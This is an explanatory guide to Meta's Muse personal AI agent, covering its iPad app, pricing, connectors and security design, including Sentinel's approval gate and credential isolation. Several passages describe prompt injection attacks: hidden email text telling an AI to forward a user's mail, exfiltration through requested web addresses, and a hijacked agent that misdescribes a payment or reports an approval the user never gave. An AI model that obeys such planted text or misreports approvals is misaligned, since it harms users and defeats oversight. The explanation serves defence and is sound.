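# Meta's Muse agent on the iPad: the October 2026 release, its work connectors and its limits

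## What Muse is and what a personal agent does

Muse is Meta's personal AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for one person in that person's accounts and on websites. Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. By 7 December it had extended the service to Canada, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Users write to Muse as they would text another person, and Muse can respond by opening a browser, filling in a form, changing a calendar or sending an email.

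When Muse appeared, major technology companies had rarely offered an AI agent to the general public, and existing agents such as OpenClaw were popular mainly with developers and programmers, according to Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026). Meta's own headline called Muse the world's first personal AI agent "built for everyone", which is more a slogan than a fact. Blake (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada*, described Muse as essentially Meta's version of Grok Bot, a rival product from SpaceXAI. Schenck (2026), in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*, thought it was the same sort of thing other big AI companies were already doing.

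### One request, handled by a chatbot and by an agent

Suppose someone has a dentist appointment on Thursday at ten, and a new meeting conflicts with it. They type a request to move the appointment to next week.

A basic chatbot replies with text. It can draft a message to the practice, suggest what to say on the phone and perhaps look up the opening hours. The user still has to find the booking, compare the free slots with the calendar, send the message, wait for a reply and correct the calendar entry.

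Muse can do most of those steps if the user has given it access to email and calendar. It can find the practice and the appointment time in the confirmation email, check which hours are free next week, open the practice's booking page in its own browser and fill in the form. If the practice accepts changes only by email, Muse can write the message, but it has to check with the user before sending it, according to Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026). The practice may not answer until the next morning, but Muse keeps working after the user closes the app and comes back to the user when something changes or when it needs a decision.

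A personal agent combines two older technologies, a conventional program and a large language model, the kind of AI system that interprets and produces text. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), an Associated Press report, compares an agent at its most basic to a conventional program that executes a job, such as launching an application. With a language model added, the program no longer needs instructions for every step. In general, the model reads the request and the contents of the page, then proposes a next step, such as clicking on a date. The surrounding software carries out that step and returns the result to the model, which proposes another. The cycle repeats until the task is finished or the agent needs the user.

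A chatbot's bad draft has no effect until the user acts on it, but an agent's mistake may take effect before the user sees it. For example, an agent might cancel a Thursday appointment at a practice that has nothing else free until February. Larger losses have happened with other agents. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* cites Summer Yue, a Meta employee who reported that an OpenClaw agent had deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email. That was a different product with different safeguards, so the case doesn't show how Muse behaves, but it does explain why so much of Muse's design, and so much of what a new user has to decide, concerns access.

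### Connectors, permissions and prompt injection

A connector is a link that the user switches on so that Muse can read or act in an outside service. The dentist request needs two, one for email and one for the calendar. *Meta's Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union* (Vegvari, 2026) lists Gmail, Google Calendar, Outlook and Spotify among the available services, along with Meta's own social platforms. A small dental practice is unlikely to have its own connector, so Muse would have to use the practice's website through its browser, much as a person would.

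That browser runs on a virtual machine, a computer that exists as software. One physical computer in a data centre can host several virtual machines, each with its own files and programs and isolated from the others. Every Muse user gets a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, called Muse Secure VM. The work happens on Meta's computers, and the iPad is mainly for giving instructions and watching, so a task can continue while the iPad is asleep. The data and login details for connected services are also stored in Meta's cloud.

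Read access lets an agent see data in a service. Write access lets it change data there or act, for instance by moving a calendar entry or sending a message. Someone who wants help finding a free hour but would rather move the appointment themselves needs to grant only read access. With email, users decide whether Muse may only read messages or also send them. Axios reported that users can also limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time.

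An approval request asks the user to allow or refuse one specific action, such as sending an email or buying something. Write access is a standing permission that the user sets in advance, and a user who has granted it can still receive approval requests. A separate program called Sentinel determines when a request goes to the user. GeekRadar's *Meta's Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026) also describes a setting for whether Meta may use the person's conversations to improve its models. This setting does not affect what Muse can read, and disconnecting Gmail leaves it unchanged.

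The last term, prompt injection, is an attack that hides instructions in a web page, email or file, where an agent may mistake them for its user's wishes. It can work because the user's request and the material the agent reads both reach the language model as text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which parts are instructions to follow. In the dentist example, Muse searches the user's inbox for a confirmation. Someone could have sent the user an email with a line in tiny white letters telling any AI system to forward the user's recent mail to an outside address. A person would be unlikely to notice the line, but the model might act on it.

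The harm from such an attack depends on the agent's permissions. An agent that can read mail but can't send anything out can be misled into giving a wrong answer, and little else. One that can read private messages, open unfamiliar websites and send email has all the permissions the attack requires. This is the best reason to consider each new connector together with the others, since one that looks harmless may add the missing permission.

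### Muse, Muse Spark and Meta AI

Muse is the agent, the product that a person installs and gives tasks to. Muse Spark is the model inside it, which interprets each request and works out the next step. On its own, Muse Spark has no calendar, no browser and no access to anyone's mail. Meta gave the two similar names, and even the technology press mixes them up. Schenck, for example, called the agent a model when introducing Muse as "an agentic model powered by Muse Spark".

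Meta announced the model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 (Kahn, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, 2026), five months before the agent. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes it as the first release from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division then less than a year old, and as the first model in what Meta calls the Muse family. "Muse" on its own therefore meant a line of models in the spring, but has meant an agent since September. Muse Glimmer, another release from earlier in the year, also shares the name.

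Meta released the Muse Spark 1.3 update on 2 September, six days before the agent. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), Meta said the update was significantly better at coding and at agentic tasks, in which a model takes actions as well as producing text. Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, told Axios that the update would help lead to personal agents.

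Meta AI is Meta's chatbot, available through its own app and website and inside WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram. When the Muse Spark model first came out, people could use it only in the Meta AI app and on meta.ai, as Holguin noted in *Meta starts its new Muse AI model family with Muse Spark*. Meta later put the same line of models into an agent, Muse. The agent differs from the chatbot in having a virtual machine, connectors and permission to act. Good test results for Muse Spark are therefore weak evidence of how well Muse will rebook an appointment, because the agent can also fail at the website, the connector or the approval step.

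Meta has kept Muse and Meta AI as separate products. On the day Muse launched in the European Union, the menu on Meta's launch announcement, *Meet Muse* (2026), still listed Meta AI as its own service. People are most likely to confuse the two on WhatsApp, where both are available. On an Apple device, they can identify the agent by its app's name, which the App Store lists as "Muse from Meta".

### What Meta announced on 8 September

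Meta's announcement describes tasks ranging from small errands, such as sending an email or booking travel, to projects that last for months. Muse can also negotiate on the user's behalf, and Meta's examples of larger tasks include selling a car for more money, lowering a bill and adjusting a training plan as the user's life changes. ABC News mentions a year-long exercise plan and setting up a new business. For goals of that size, Muse first helps the user draw up a plan and then moves the work along by itself. Blake adds customer service, creating documents and monitoring things in the background.

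Muse is meant to make suggestions without being asked. It also remembers what users tell it, though they can tell it to forget particular things. In Meta's example of a dinner party, Muse turns a recipe video that the user saved on Instagram into a shopping list, suggests a menu and accounts for the guests' dietary restrictions before sending the invitations. Users can also name their agent, make an avatar for it and adjust how it communicates.

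This description comes from Meta itself. Its announcement contains no figures on how often Muse completes such tasks, how long they take or how much users have saved on bills. The Associated Press wrote more cautiously that an agent can "theoretically" handle an email exchange from start to finish.

Muse was open to people aged 18 and over, at first only in the United States. It came as an app for iPhones and Android phones and as a website, muse.ai, and people could also message it in WhatsApp (SiliconANGLE, *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse*, 2026). There was no iPad app yet. Meta promised that support for its AI glasses would follow soon. The basic service was free, with paid subscriptions for heavier use. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had published a long essay in August promising everyone a capable personal agent.

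### Timeline

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 September | Meta launches Muse in the United States |
| 18 September | Muse becomes available in Canada |
| 20 September | News breaks that Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping on Amazon.com |
| 7 October | Meta releases the iPad app |
| 24 November | Muse launches in the United Kingdom |
| 7 December | Muse launches in the European Union |

Most of these dates are firm. *Meta launches Muse for iPad following weeks as the top iPhone app* (Hall, 2026) and *You Can Now Download Meta's Muse AI for iPad in Canada* (Blake, 2026) were both published on 7 October. *Meta expands Muse to the U.K* (Hutchinson, 2026) and *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK* (Levytam, 2026) both give 24 November as the date Muse arrived in Britain, on phones, the web and WhatsApp together.

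*Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) appeared at 11:05 p.m. Seattle time on 20 September, when it was already the 21st in New York and London. Accounts of the dispute may therefore give either date.

Muse appeared in app stores in the European Union shortly before Meta announced it. Vegvari reported on 7 December that users in Romania and Germany were among the first to notice the app, and Meta's post followed an hour later.

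## The iPad app: who can install it, what it adds and what it costs

Meta released Muse for the iPad on 7 October 2026, in version 10.0 of the app. Blake reported that it requires iPadOS 18.0 or later. That covers the standard iPad from the seventh generation (2019) onward, the iPad Air and iPad mini from 2019, and the iPad Pro from 2018. Users must be 18 or over and in a country where Meta offers Muse. The download is free, though AppleInsider's *Meta's Muse is now on the iPad App Store. Leave it there* (2026) advised readers not to install it.

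Blake called the app a native version, and Levytam's (2026) *Meta's Muse Comes to iPad With Business App Connectors* described a native tablet interface. An iPad can usually run an iPhone app, but the app keeps the proportions of a phone screen, and enlarging it only makes everything bigger. A native app has a layout made for the tablet, though that layout can still be poor. iDrop News' *Instagram's Official iPad App Is Finally Here* describes Meta's Facebook app for the iPad as technically native but clumsily stretched. Meta pitched the new Muse app as being "for when your phone feels too small and your laptop feels too far."

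The iPad version came 29 days after the phone versions, while Instagram took about 15 years to get an iPad version. A likely reason, according to Begeek's *Meta lance Muse sur iPad à toute vitesse, bien plus vite qu’Instagram* (2026), is that an interface made mostly of text is easier to adapt than one built on photos and video, where the format and resolution of every image matter. Muse also does its work on Meta's computers, so the iPad app does little more than show the conversation and pass on the user's instructions.

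The contrast with Instagram is striking partly because Instagram was so late. Notebookcheck described Meta as having resisted a native version for 15 years, despite repeated promises. Two other Meta apps arrived much sooner after the first iPad went on sale in April 2010. According to iDrop News, Messenger followed in August 2011 and Facebook in October of that year. Compared with those two apps, 29 days is still fast, but the difference is a matter of months.

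### What only iPad users gained

The App Store notes for the update, which Hall reproduced in full, have four entries. Only one is about the tablet, a single line announcing that Muse is available on the iPad. Two others cover new connectors, some for business software such as QuickBooks and GitHub and some for everyday apps such as Notion. The fourth is about finding customers. Given a business goal, Muse will plan marketing content, prepare client pitches and create product pages, with the user's approval.

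Nothing in the notes limits those three entries to the iPad. The iPhone and iPad versions share one App Store listing, and connectors are part of the agent, which runs in Meta's cloud, so they should work from any device. A user shouldn't need an iPad, for example, to have Muse read their QuickBooks accounts. Begeek wrote that the list of connectors grew with the iPad version. The timing is right, but the wording could suggest that the new connectors are tied to the iPad.

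What the iPad itself adds, then, is a larger screen and whatever the system lets a person do with it.

### Muse beside another app

Meta's release notes do not mention multitasking. DoNews' *Meta Muse AI智能体登陆iPad并新增七大连接器* (2026), a short Chinese news item, reports that the app supports multitasking on the large screen. It is poor evidence, because it doesn't name a single feature and a notice under the text says that an AI model generated it. Native iPad apps can normally share the screen because iPadOS arranges the windows, but developers have also been able to make apps that run only in full screen. Users can check by opening Muse and trying to put a second app next to it.

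How apps can share the screen depends on the iPadOS version. On iPadOS 18, the oldest that Muse supports, Split View places two apps side by side and Slide Over floats a narrow window above other apps. Some models also have Stage Manager, which shows several windows at once but does not let people resize or place them freely, a limit that Six Colors (2025) criticized.

Apple replaced most of this in iPadOS 26 with windows that behave much like those on a Mac. MacStories describes a menu that divides the screen into halves, thirds or quarters. Choosing halves puts the current app next to the most recently used one, with a handle for resizing them, much like the old Split View. Slide Over returned in a changed form in iPadOS 26.1, according to the website longform.social, and since 26.2 users have been able to open it by dragging an app to the edge of the screen.

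Users can watch Muse work in one half of the screen while they do something else in the other. This is reassuring at first but seldom necessary, because Muse keeps working when the app is closed.

Checking Muse's work is a better reason to have two windows, because its approval requests protect users only if they read what they are approving. Suppose Muse drafts an email quoting a client a price based on figures from a spreadsheet, then asks for permission to send it. With the spreadsheet in one half of the screen and the draft in the other, the user can compare each number before approving. On a phone, the user has to switch between two apps and remember the numbers, and will be more tempted to approve the email without checking it.

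### The iPad compared with the other versions

Hardy (2026) noted in *Meta's Muse AI agent app comes to iPad* that Muse already had a Mac app when the iPad version appeared. There are now at least seven ways to reach the agent. Because it runs in Meta's cloud, all of them should give access to the same memory and connected accounts. A person can start a task on the phone and read the result on the iPad, so the choice of version matters little and is easy to change.

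| Version | What it requires | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | iOS 18 or later | It is usually within reach when Muse needs an answer |
| Android phone | The Muse app for Android | The same |
| iPad | iPadOS 18.0 or later | Room to read long drafts and check them against other documents |
| Mac | The Muse app for Mac | A full keyboard, and the user's other work is often already there |
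| Web | A browser, at muse.ai | No installation, and it also serves people with Windows computers |
| WhatsApp | A WhatsApp account | Short requests without another app to learn |
| Muse Charm | A $299 device, sold in the United States | Spoken requests without taking out a phone |

The iPhone requirement comes from iClarified's *Meta Launches Muse, a Personal AI Agent That Handles Everyday Tasks* (2026). Owners of iPads too old for iPadOS 18 cannot install the app, but they may still be able to use muse.ai in the browser, which is worth trying before buying a new tablet.

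The main alternative to Muse on the iPad is Muse on the Mac. Both have room for a document and a conversation, and the Mac is better for typing, so someone who already uses Muse at a desk gains little from the iPad app besides portability. The app is more useful to someone whose main computer is an iPad, or who has been reading Muse's drafts on a phone. WhatsApp suits people who already spend their day in it, but a long plan or a table of prices is awkward to study in a busy chat list.

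The Muse Charm is a small gadget that went on sale in December. Hale (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse Charm Goes on Sale at $299* that the price includes 12 months of Verizon 5G if the owner activates it by 31 December 2027. The owner can't move the plan to another account, and Meta hasn't published a price for the second year. The iPad app adds no mobile-data cost for people who already own an iPad and use it on Wi-Fi.

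### The free service and the paid plans

Muse has a free tier and two subscriptions, Power and Maximum, which cost $20 and $100 a month when the iPad app came out. The prices were the same in mid-November, when *What Muse's paid-only AI phone calls mean for you* (Owen, 2026) described what each plan includes, relying on a report by the news site TechCrunch.

| Plan | Price per month | Weekly allowance |
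|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Limited; Meta's launch announcement gives no figure |
| Power | $20 | 500 million tokens |
| Maximum | $100 | 3 billion tokens |

A token is a small piece of text, in English about three-quarters of a word on average. Five hundred million tokens a week would be more than enough for a chatbot, but an agent uses far more because the model may have to process the user's request, the history of the task and the current web page again at every step. As an invented example, suppose a task takes 50 steps and the model processes 20,000 tokens at each. The task uses a million tokens, so the Power plan covers 500 such tasks a week. A long research job or a project that runs in the background for days could use many times as much. Owen also calls the units "Muse tokens", and Meta may not count them exactly as developers count ordinary tokens.

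Maximum costs five times as much as Power and allows six times as many tokens. For someone who uses the full allowance every week, a billion tokens costs a little over $9 on Power and a little under $8 on Maximum. That discount is too small to justify upgrading, so Maximum makes sense only for someone who regularly runs out of tokens on Power.

Meta described Muse as "free for most of what people need", and Hall called it mostly free. Neither description specifies how many tasks a week are free, so it makes sense to start without a subscription and see how long the free allowance lasts. New users can also get more free use with a referral code from an existing user. When the iPad app appeared, a code was worth a billion extra tokens, or two weeks of the Power allowance.

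Besides having a higher limit, subscribers are the only users who can have Muse telephone businesses in the United States, a feature added in November. Owen recommends trying this on unimportant calls first, because many businesses hang up on AI callers and TechCrunch did not explain how calls count against the weekly allowance. On 12 October Meta released Muse Wonder, a newer model than the Muse Spark line the agent launched with. The Rundown University's *Muse Wonder* (2026) reports that the model would reach the Muse app in a separate rollout, starting with subscribers. Meta says Wonder is better at finding relevant details from earlier conversations and at staying with a difficult task.

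These are American prices. Blake gave Canadian readers the same two figures without naming the currency, so Canadians can check the price in the App Store before they subscribe. For India, where Muse had not yet launched, Free Press Journal's *Meta Muse India Pricing Tipped* (2026) reported expected prices of 1,799 and 8,999 rupees a month, which Meta had not confirmed.

### Downloads and rankings

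Muse became popular quickly, though the published numbers measure different things and none of them counts iPad users separately.

The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that people had installed Muse more than 6.6 million times, a figure that Begeek published on 9 October, a month after the launch. The estimate includes installations by people who opened the app only once, and leaves out anyone who used Muse only on the web or in WhatsApp. The iPad app was two days old at the time and can hardly have affected the total.

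App Store charts rank apps against each other in one country over a recent period, but they do not measure how many people downloaded an app or kept it. Hall wrote on 7 October that Muse had been the top free iPhone app in the United States for several weeks. His site had reported on 18 September that Muse had overtaken ChatGPT, so by 7 October the run had lasted just under three weeks. Muse also reached first place in Canada within days of its launch, and Blake added that its downloads there were ahead of ChatGPT's early downloads. That comparison somewhat favours Muse, since ChatGPT was only a website for its first six months and many of its early users had no app to download.

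## How Muse carries out a task and when it asks for approval

Suppose a Muse user has missed an $84 electricity bill and types on the iPad, "Find the overdue electricity bill and pay it." The user has connected Gmail with read access, and Muse has a stored password for the electricity company's website. This task tests most of the design because the agent has to read private mail, log in to an account and spend money.

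Most of what outsiders know about that design comes from Meta. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) gives the most detailed account, but only of the system as it was at launch. Sheasha is a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs and so has an interest in the product looking safe. Independent checks cover only parts of the system.

### Two separate areas on one machine

The request goes from the iPad straight to the user's Muse Secure VM, a fairly small Linux virtual machine in Meta's cloud that serves only that account. XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026) compared the results of several users' inspections of their own machines and reported two virtual processors, a little under 8 gigabytes of memory and, in one case, about 100 gigabytes of permanent storage. Meta doesn't guarantee any of these figures. One of the users, Rohan Adwankar, also saw Meta replace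 the machine during a system update and attach the old storage to the new one.

Sheasha describes two isolated areas on this machine. The first, the runtime cell, holds the agent, the user's working files and the tools the agent runs. The cell is a container, a closed-off part of a computer whose programs have their own file system and can't normally reach anything outside it. Even a program with full administrator rights in the cell has no special rights on the rest of the machine.

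The second area holds what the agent must not be able to access. Sentinel runs there, alongside the stored credentials and, according to XenoSpectrum, the database that records the agent's work. A separate set of models also runs there and checks the traffic to and from Muse Spark for signs of prompt injection and other problems.

Meta divided the system this way because the agent regularly reads material from strangers. Meta trained the model to be aware of prompt injection, but Sheasha doesn't rely on that training and assumes that the agent may be under attack at any time. If a malicious web page takes control of the agent, the attacker gains the runtime cell but still has to get past Sentinel. This protection works only as long as the barriers between the parts hold. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reported that Meta's engineers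 were still repairing the outer barrier, between the users' machines and Meta's own systems, in the last weeks before launch.

Some of the work happens outside the user's machine. The language model is too large to run there, so Muse sends the model the data it needs for each step and gets its answer back. XenoSpectrum reports that the browser also runs elsewhere, in another virtual environment that the user's machine reaches through an intermediary service, although Meta's announcement describes a machine "with its own browser". Users can still watch the browser work. The separation should help if a web page exploits a flaw in the browser, since the user's files are on a different machine.

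### From the request to the login page

Muse starts with a plan. To pay the electricity bill, it might plan to search the mail for the bill, note the amount and due date, log in to the company's website, check that the bill is still unpaid and pay it. The plan can change along the way. For example, if the search finds two reminders for different amounts, the agent has to work out whether the second replaces the first or is owed in addition, and a sensible agent would ask the user.

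Muse can split larger jobs among several agents working at once, and it can write small programs when it lacks a tool. Neither should be necessary for one bill. SiliconANGLE reported that the free allowance at launch was 100 million tokens a week, which would cover about a hundred 50-step tasks if each used a million tokens.

The mail search goes through the Gmail connector. Sentinel checks it like any other action and allows it without asking the user, who has already granted read access. Muse then opens the electricity company's website in its browser. According to XenoSpectrum, the part of the agent that operates web pages gets the information it needs to click and type, but it can't run arbitrary JavaScript on them. JavaScript is the programming language that controls most of what a web page does, and an agent that could run it freely on a page where the user is logged in could take many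 actions that the page's buttons don't allow.

### Passwords that the agent can use but not see

The website now asks for the password, which Muse is able to use without the model ever reading it. Muse keeps passwords and other credentials in a store on the user's machine, outside the runtime cell. Columbus (2026), in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*, explains how this works for connected services, where the credential is usually a token, in this case a long string of characters that proves the right of access and has nothing to do with the tokens in Muse's price plans. The steps are these:

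1. The agent prepares a request to the service without having the real token.
2. The request leaves the runtime cell and arrives at Sentinel.
3. If Sentinel allows the request, it inserts the real token at the point where the request leaves for the internet.
4. The service receives a normal request with a valid token and sends its answer.

Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, says the agent works with "surrogate tokens", which stand in for the real ones. A stolen surrogate is of little use because it gives no access by itself. Meta promises the same protection for payment details and passwords, including passwords a user types into Muse's browser. In shops that accept it, the payment service Link also supplies a card number that works only once. Meta has announced support for the password manager 1Password, so that people could use logins already saved there.

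All this protects the password from theft, but it doesn't stop the agent from misusing the account, because a logged-in agent can do whatever the login allows. If hidden instructions take over the agent on the electricity company's website, they can't make it reveal the password, but they could make it try to change the billing address or cancel the contract.

The store also protects only what is in it. Many companies email login codes and password reset links, and an agent with read access to the inbox can read them. For a bank account or anything similarly important, it is better to get the codes from an authenticator app that Muse can't reach.

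### How Sentinel checks what leaves the machine

The agent has found the electricity bill, logged in and entered $84. Its proposal to submit the payment now goes to Sentinel, which can allow it, block it or send it to the user. According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel first checks whether an existing policy covers the action. The policy can come from a permission the user gave earlier, such as read access to Gmail. If no policy covers the action, the user gets an approval request. In this example, the agent can search the user's mail without a new request, but the user must approve the payment.

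Sentinel checks everything that Muse sends to the internet, including requests that look harmless. Even a request to open a web page can leak private data. For example, an attacker could hide instructions in an email that direct Muse to open a page whose address ends with the user's account number. The website's owner could then read the number in the site's log of requested addresses. A system that checked only emails and purchases would miss this leak.

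Sentinel checks every request but can still miss bad ones. An agent that looks for a plumber or compares hotel prices has to open unfamiliar pages, and asking the user to approve each one would be too tedious. The rules therefore have to allow some requests without asking, and users have to trust Meta's judgement about which ones.

### Why the question does not come from the agent

Sentinel sends the permission request directly to the user, so the request doesn't pass through the model that proposed the action. This matters most when the model has been fooled.

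The email with the bill could contain a hidden instruction to pay a different account and treat the payment as already approved. If the agent were responsible for getting approval, the attacker would have to manipulate only one model. The agent might then skip the question, describe the payment to the user as the electricity bill, or report an approval the user never gave. In Muse, a separate program asks the user for approval and receives the answer, and the agent can't override it, so even an attacker who completely manipulated the agent would still need a person to approve the payment.

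The Agents Rule of Two, a rule of thumb Meta had earlier published for developers, explains why a person has to be involved. It lists three abilities: reading material that an attacker may have written, reaching private data, and changing things or communicating with the outside. An agent may have any two of these without supervision, but one that needs all three should have a human check on it. Paying a bill from an email needs all three, as do most of the errands that make Muse worth installing, so Meta can't simply remove the approval requests to make the agent more convenient.

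A carefully worded request might mislead Sentinel as well as Muse. Meta calls Sentinel an agent too, which suggests that a language model may do some of its judging. Separating Sentinel from the material Muse reads makes it harder to mislead, but perhaps not impossible. Meta evidently expects some attacks to succeed, because it offers security researchers up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single user. Sheasha also writes that Muse "can and will still make mistakes".

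The other weakness is the user, who may approve a request that accurately describes a payment that should not be made. "Your bill is overdue" is among the most common pretexts in fraudulent email, and a fake reminder needs no hidden instructions because the user has already asked the agent to find an overdue bill and pay it. The agent may follow the email's link to a convincing copy of the company's website. The approval request would then show an $84 payment to the wrong recipient, and a hurried user would approve it. Before approving a payment, users should compare the recipient and web address with an older bill they know is real. Telling Muse to start from the company's own website and ignore links in the email is safer still.

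### When Muse asks and when it goes ahead

Besides emails and purchases, Mathrubhumi lists money transfers among the actions that need the user's approval. Muse can carry out less risky tasks without asking again if the user has already authorized them. Meta's executives told Axios that they had deliberately limited the number of approval requests because people who have to approve every small action start approving by reflex.

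Anthropic found some evidence for this in Claude Code, its agent for programmers. Users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and the more prompts they saw, the less attention they paid to each. The approval rate alone is weak evidence, since most of the actions may have been reasonable. The loss of attention is more worrying, and there is no obvious reason why people who use Muse for their bills should be more careful than programmers. Asking fewer questions about more important matters is probably the right choice, but it makes the permissions a user grants in advance more important, because Muse doesn't ask again before acting on them.

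For the electricity bill, permission for a single payment is enough. A standing permission to pay whatever the company charges would save a tap each month, but it would also let Muse pay a bill that was ten times too high. Someone who wants the bill paid automatically can usually arrange that with the electricity company.

Muse can't finish the payment until the user answers the approval request. If the request arrives at eleven at night and the user doesn't see it until the next afternoon, the bill is another day late. Muse's notifications are therefore worth leaving on, at least for people who give it tasks with deadlines.

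### The record of what Muse has done

After the payment, the user can look up what happened in the audit trail, which Meta promises will be a complete record of what Muse has done and plans to do. For this task, it should include the mail search, the website visit and the payment. The record of planned actions is at least as useful, because Muse can run tasks on a schedule, and an instruction the user gave in October and forgot may still be running in December.

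The audit trail is stored in a database in the protected area of the machine, so an agent under an attacker's control should not be able to alter or delete it. That makes it better evidence than the agent's summary in the chat. Neither can show that the electricity company received the money, so the user needs the company's confirmation or a bank statement to check that.

Only the user can see the audit trail. Columbus found no equivalent for an employer's security staff, so users have reason to ask their employer before connecting a work account.

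### Taking access back and making Muse forget

Users can change Muse's access to a service or disconnect the service at any time. They can tell Muse to forget something, and they can also view, edit and download the memories and files on their machine. Looking at these directly is more reliable than asking Muse what is there. Using one of these controls doesn't change the others.

| What the user wants | What to do | What stays as it was |
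|---|---|---|
| Muse reads mail but can't send it | Change the email permission to read access | Muse can still use what it reads in other tasks |
| Muse stops reading mail | Disconnect the email service | Facts and files that Muse has already saved |
| Muse forgets a particular fact | Tell Muse to forget it, or edit the memory | The email or file that the fact came from |
| A stored password stops working | Change the password on the website | Anything Muse did while logged in |
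| Meta doesn't train its models on the conversations | Opt out of training | Muse's memory and its access to services |

Someone who wants Muse to forget information from a connected service should disconnect the service before clearing the memory. For example, Muse may have saved the user's electricity account number from an old bill in Gmail. If the user tells it to forget the number but leaves Gmail connected, Muse can find the number again the next time it searches the mail. Meta also backs up the data continuously, so a copy may survive in a backup for some time.

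The user can also withdraw Muse's access through the connected service. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access to an account without giving it the password, and they list the programs with such access in the account settings. Removing Muse from that list ends its access even if something has gone wrong in the Muse app. But some services use an API key, a kind of password for programs. Columbus points out that a key given to Muse doesn't appear among the OAuth permissions, so the user has to cancel it separately at the service that issued it.

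### What Meta may do with the data

Meta may use what people write to Muse for its models unless they opt out. It is best to opt out before the first real task, because a company can't easily remove a conversation from a model already trained on it. Some data still leaves the user's machine after they opt out. Muse Spark has to process the relevant parts of an email to act on it, and Sheasha writes that some technical data about how the system is running also leaves the machine.

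Advertising is the more sensitive subject, because Meta earns most of its money from it. Meta promises that Muse doesn't share a user's conversations, or the data on the user's machine, with Meta's ad systems. The promise doesn't clearly cover the records that Muse's actions leave in other services, including Meta's own. If Muse searches Facebook for a used bicycle, Facebook may well record that the account has been looking for bicycles, as it would if the user had done the search.

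Users have to trust Meta to keep both promises. According to SiliconANGLE, David Singleton, who leads engineering for consumer products at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told Wired that Meta's policies forbid it to look inside users' machines but that it technically could. The isolation around the runtime cell keeps out other users and limits what a hijacked agent can do, but it doesn't protect users from Meta, which owns the computers.

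Most email and cloud storage providers can also read their users' data. But Muse can bring together mail, calendar, health and financial data in one place, and data a company can read can also be stolen by a dishonest employee or an intruder, or disclosed under a court order. For people who already keep their mail with Google, connecting it to Muse means a second company could read it, and whether that is acceptable depends mostly on how much they trust Meta.

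### Muse Confidential VM

Meta has promised to address this problem with Muse Confidential VM, which would encrypt the whole machine, including the user's data and conversations, with a key that only the user holds. Ordinary encryption protects stored data, but a computer normally has to decrypt the data to work with it, and whoever runs the computer can then read it. Meta therefore plans to use a trusted execution environment, in which the processor hides the contents of memory even from the computer's owner while programs are running.

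At launch, Meta said the feature would arrive "later this year". Columbus still described it as a plan on 22 September, and there was no sign of a release by early December. The safest assumption is that anyone who installs Muse now gets the ordinary Secure VM, which Meta can read.

If the confidential version arrives, users should first check whether the language model also runs in a protected environment. Muse now sends data out of the user's machine for the model to process, so encrypting the machine alone won't keep that data from Meta. Users should also find out what happens if they lose the key, because Meta may be unable to restore data it can't read. Even with encryption, Muse could pay the electricity bill to the wrong company, so the user would still have to read the approval request.

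## Connecting work software to Muse

Muse needed an inbox and one website to pay the electricity bill. Office work usually draws on more sources, such as an invoice in accounting software, a customer's last message in email and a logo in a design program. The release notes that Hall reproduced list eleven services that Muse can connect to for such work: Asana, Canva, Dropbox, Figma, QuickBooks, GitHub, Klaviyo, Zoom, Notion, Granola and Meta's own ad accounts.

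Meta had announced all eleven on 29 September, eight days before the iPad app came out, under the name Muse for Small Business. *Meta gives small businesses an AI agent that knows their work* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Muse for Small Business as a set of skills and connectors for the existing agent. *Meta Muse for Small Business Automates Operations* (Foroudian, 2026) lists other services that are not in the release notes, including Shopify, Stripe, Slack and Box.

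### What Muse can do in each service

The release notes name the services but don't list what Muse may read or change in each. Pogorelec and Cross (2026) both describe some uses, but Cross's *Meta Muse for Small Business Links Shopify and Stripe* is a less dependable source, and its details need checking in the app. "Not specified" in the table means that neither source gives a use for that service. The last column describes how these services usually work, whether a person or Muse makes the mistake.

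| Service | What people use it for | What Muse reads or changes | Undoing a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asana | Assigning and tracking a team's tasks | Not specified | Usually easy, though colleagues may already have acted on a wrong task |
| Notion | Notes, documents and simple databases | Reads discussions and notes; changes not specified | Usually easy, from the page history or the trash |
| Granola | Transcripts and notes of meetings | Not specified | Easy for the notes, impossible once an outsider has read them |
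| Zoom | Video meetings | Not specified | The host can reschedule, but guests will have seen the cancellation |
| Dropbox | Storing and sharing files | Reads documents such as invoices; changes not specified | Usually possible for some weeks after a deletion |
| Canva | Flyers, slides and social media posts | Uses the owner's templates to make editable designs | Easy until someone prints or publishes the design |
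| Figma | Layouts for apps and websites | Not specified | Usually easy, from the version history |
| QuickBooks | Accounts and invoices | Reads the accounts; may mark expenses as reconciled | Possible but laborious, especially after a tax return |
| GitHub | Program code and its history | Not specified | Easy for the code, harder if the change has already reached customers |
| Klaviyo | Marketing emails and texts to customers | Not specified | Impossible after sending |
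| Meta ad accounts | Advertising on Facebook and Instagram | Reads results and drafts campaigns | The owner can stop an ad but won't get the money back |

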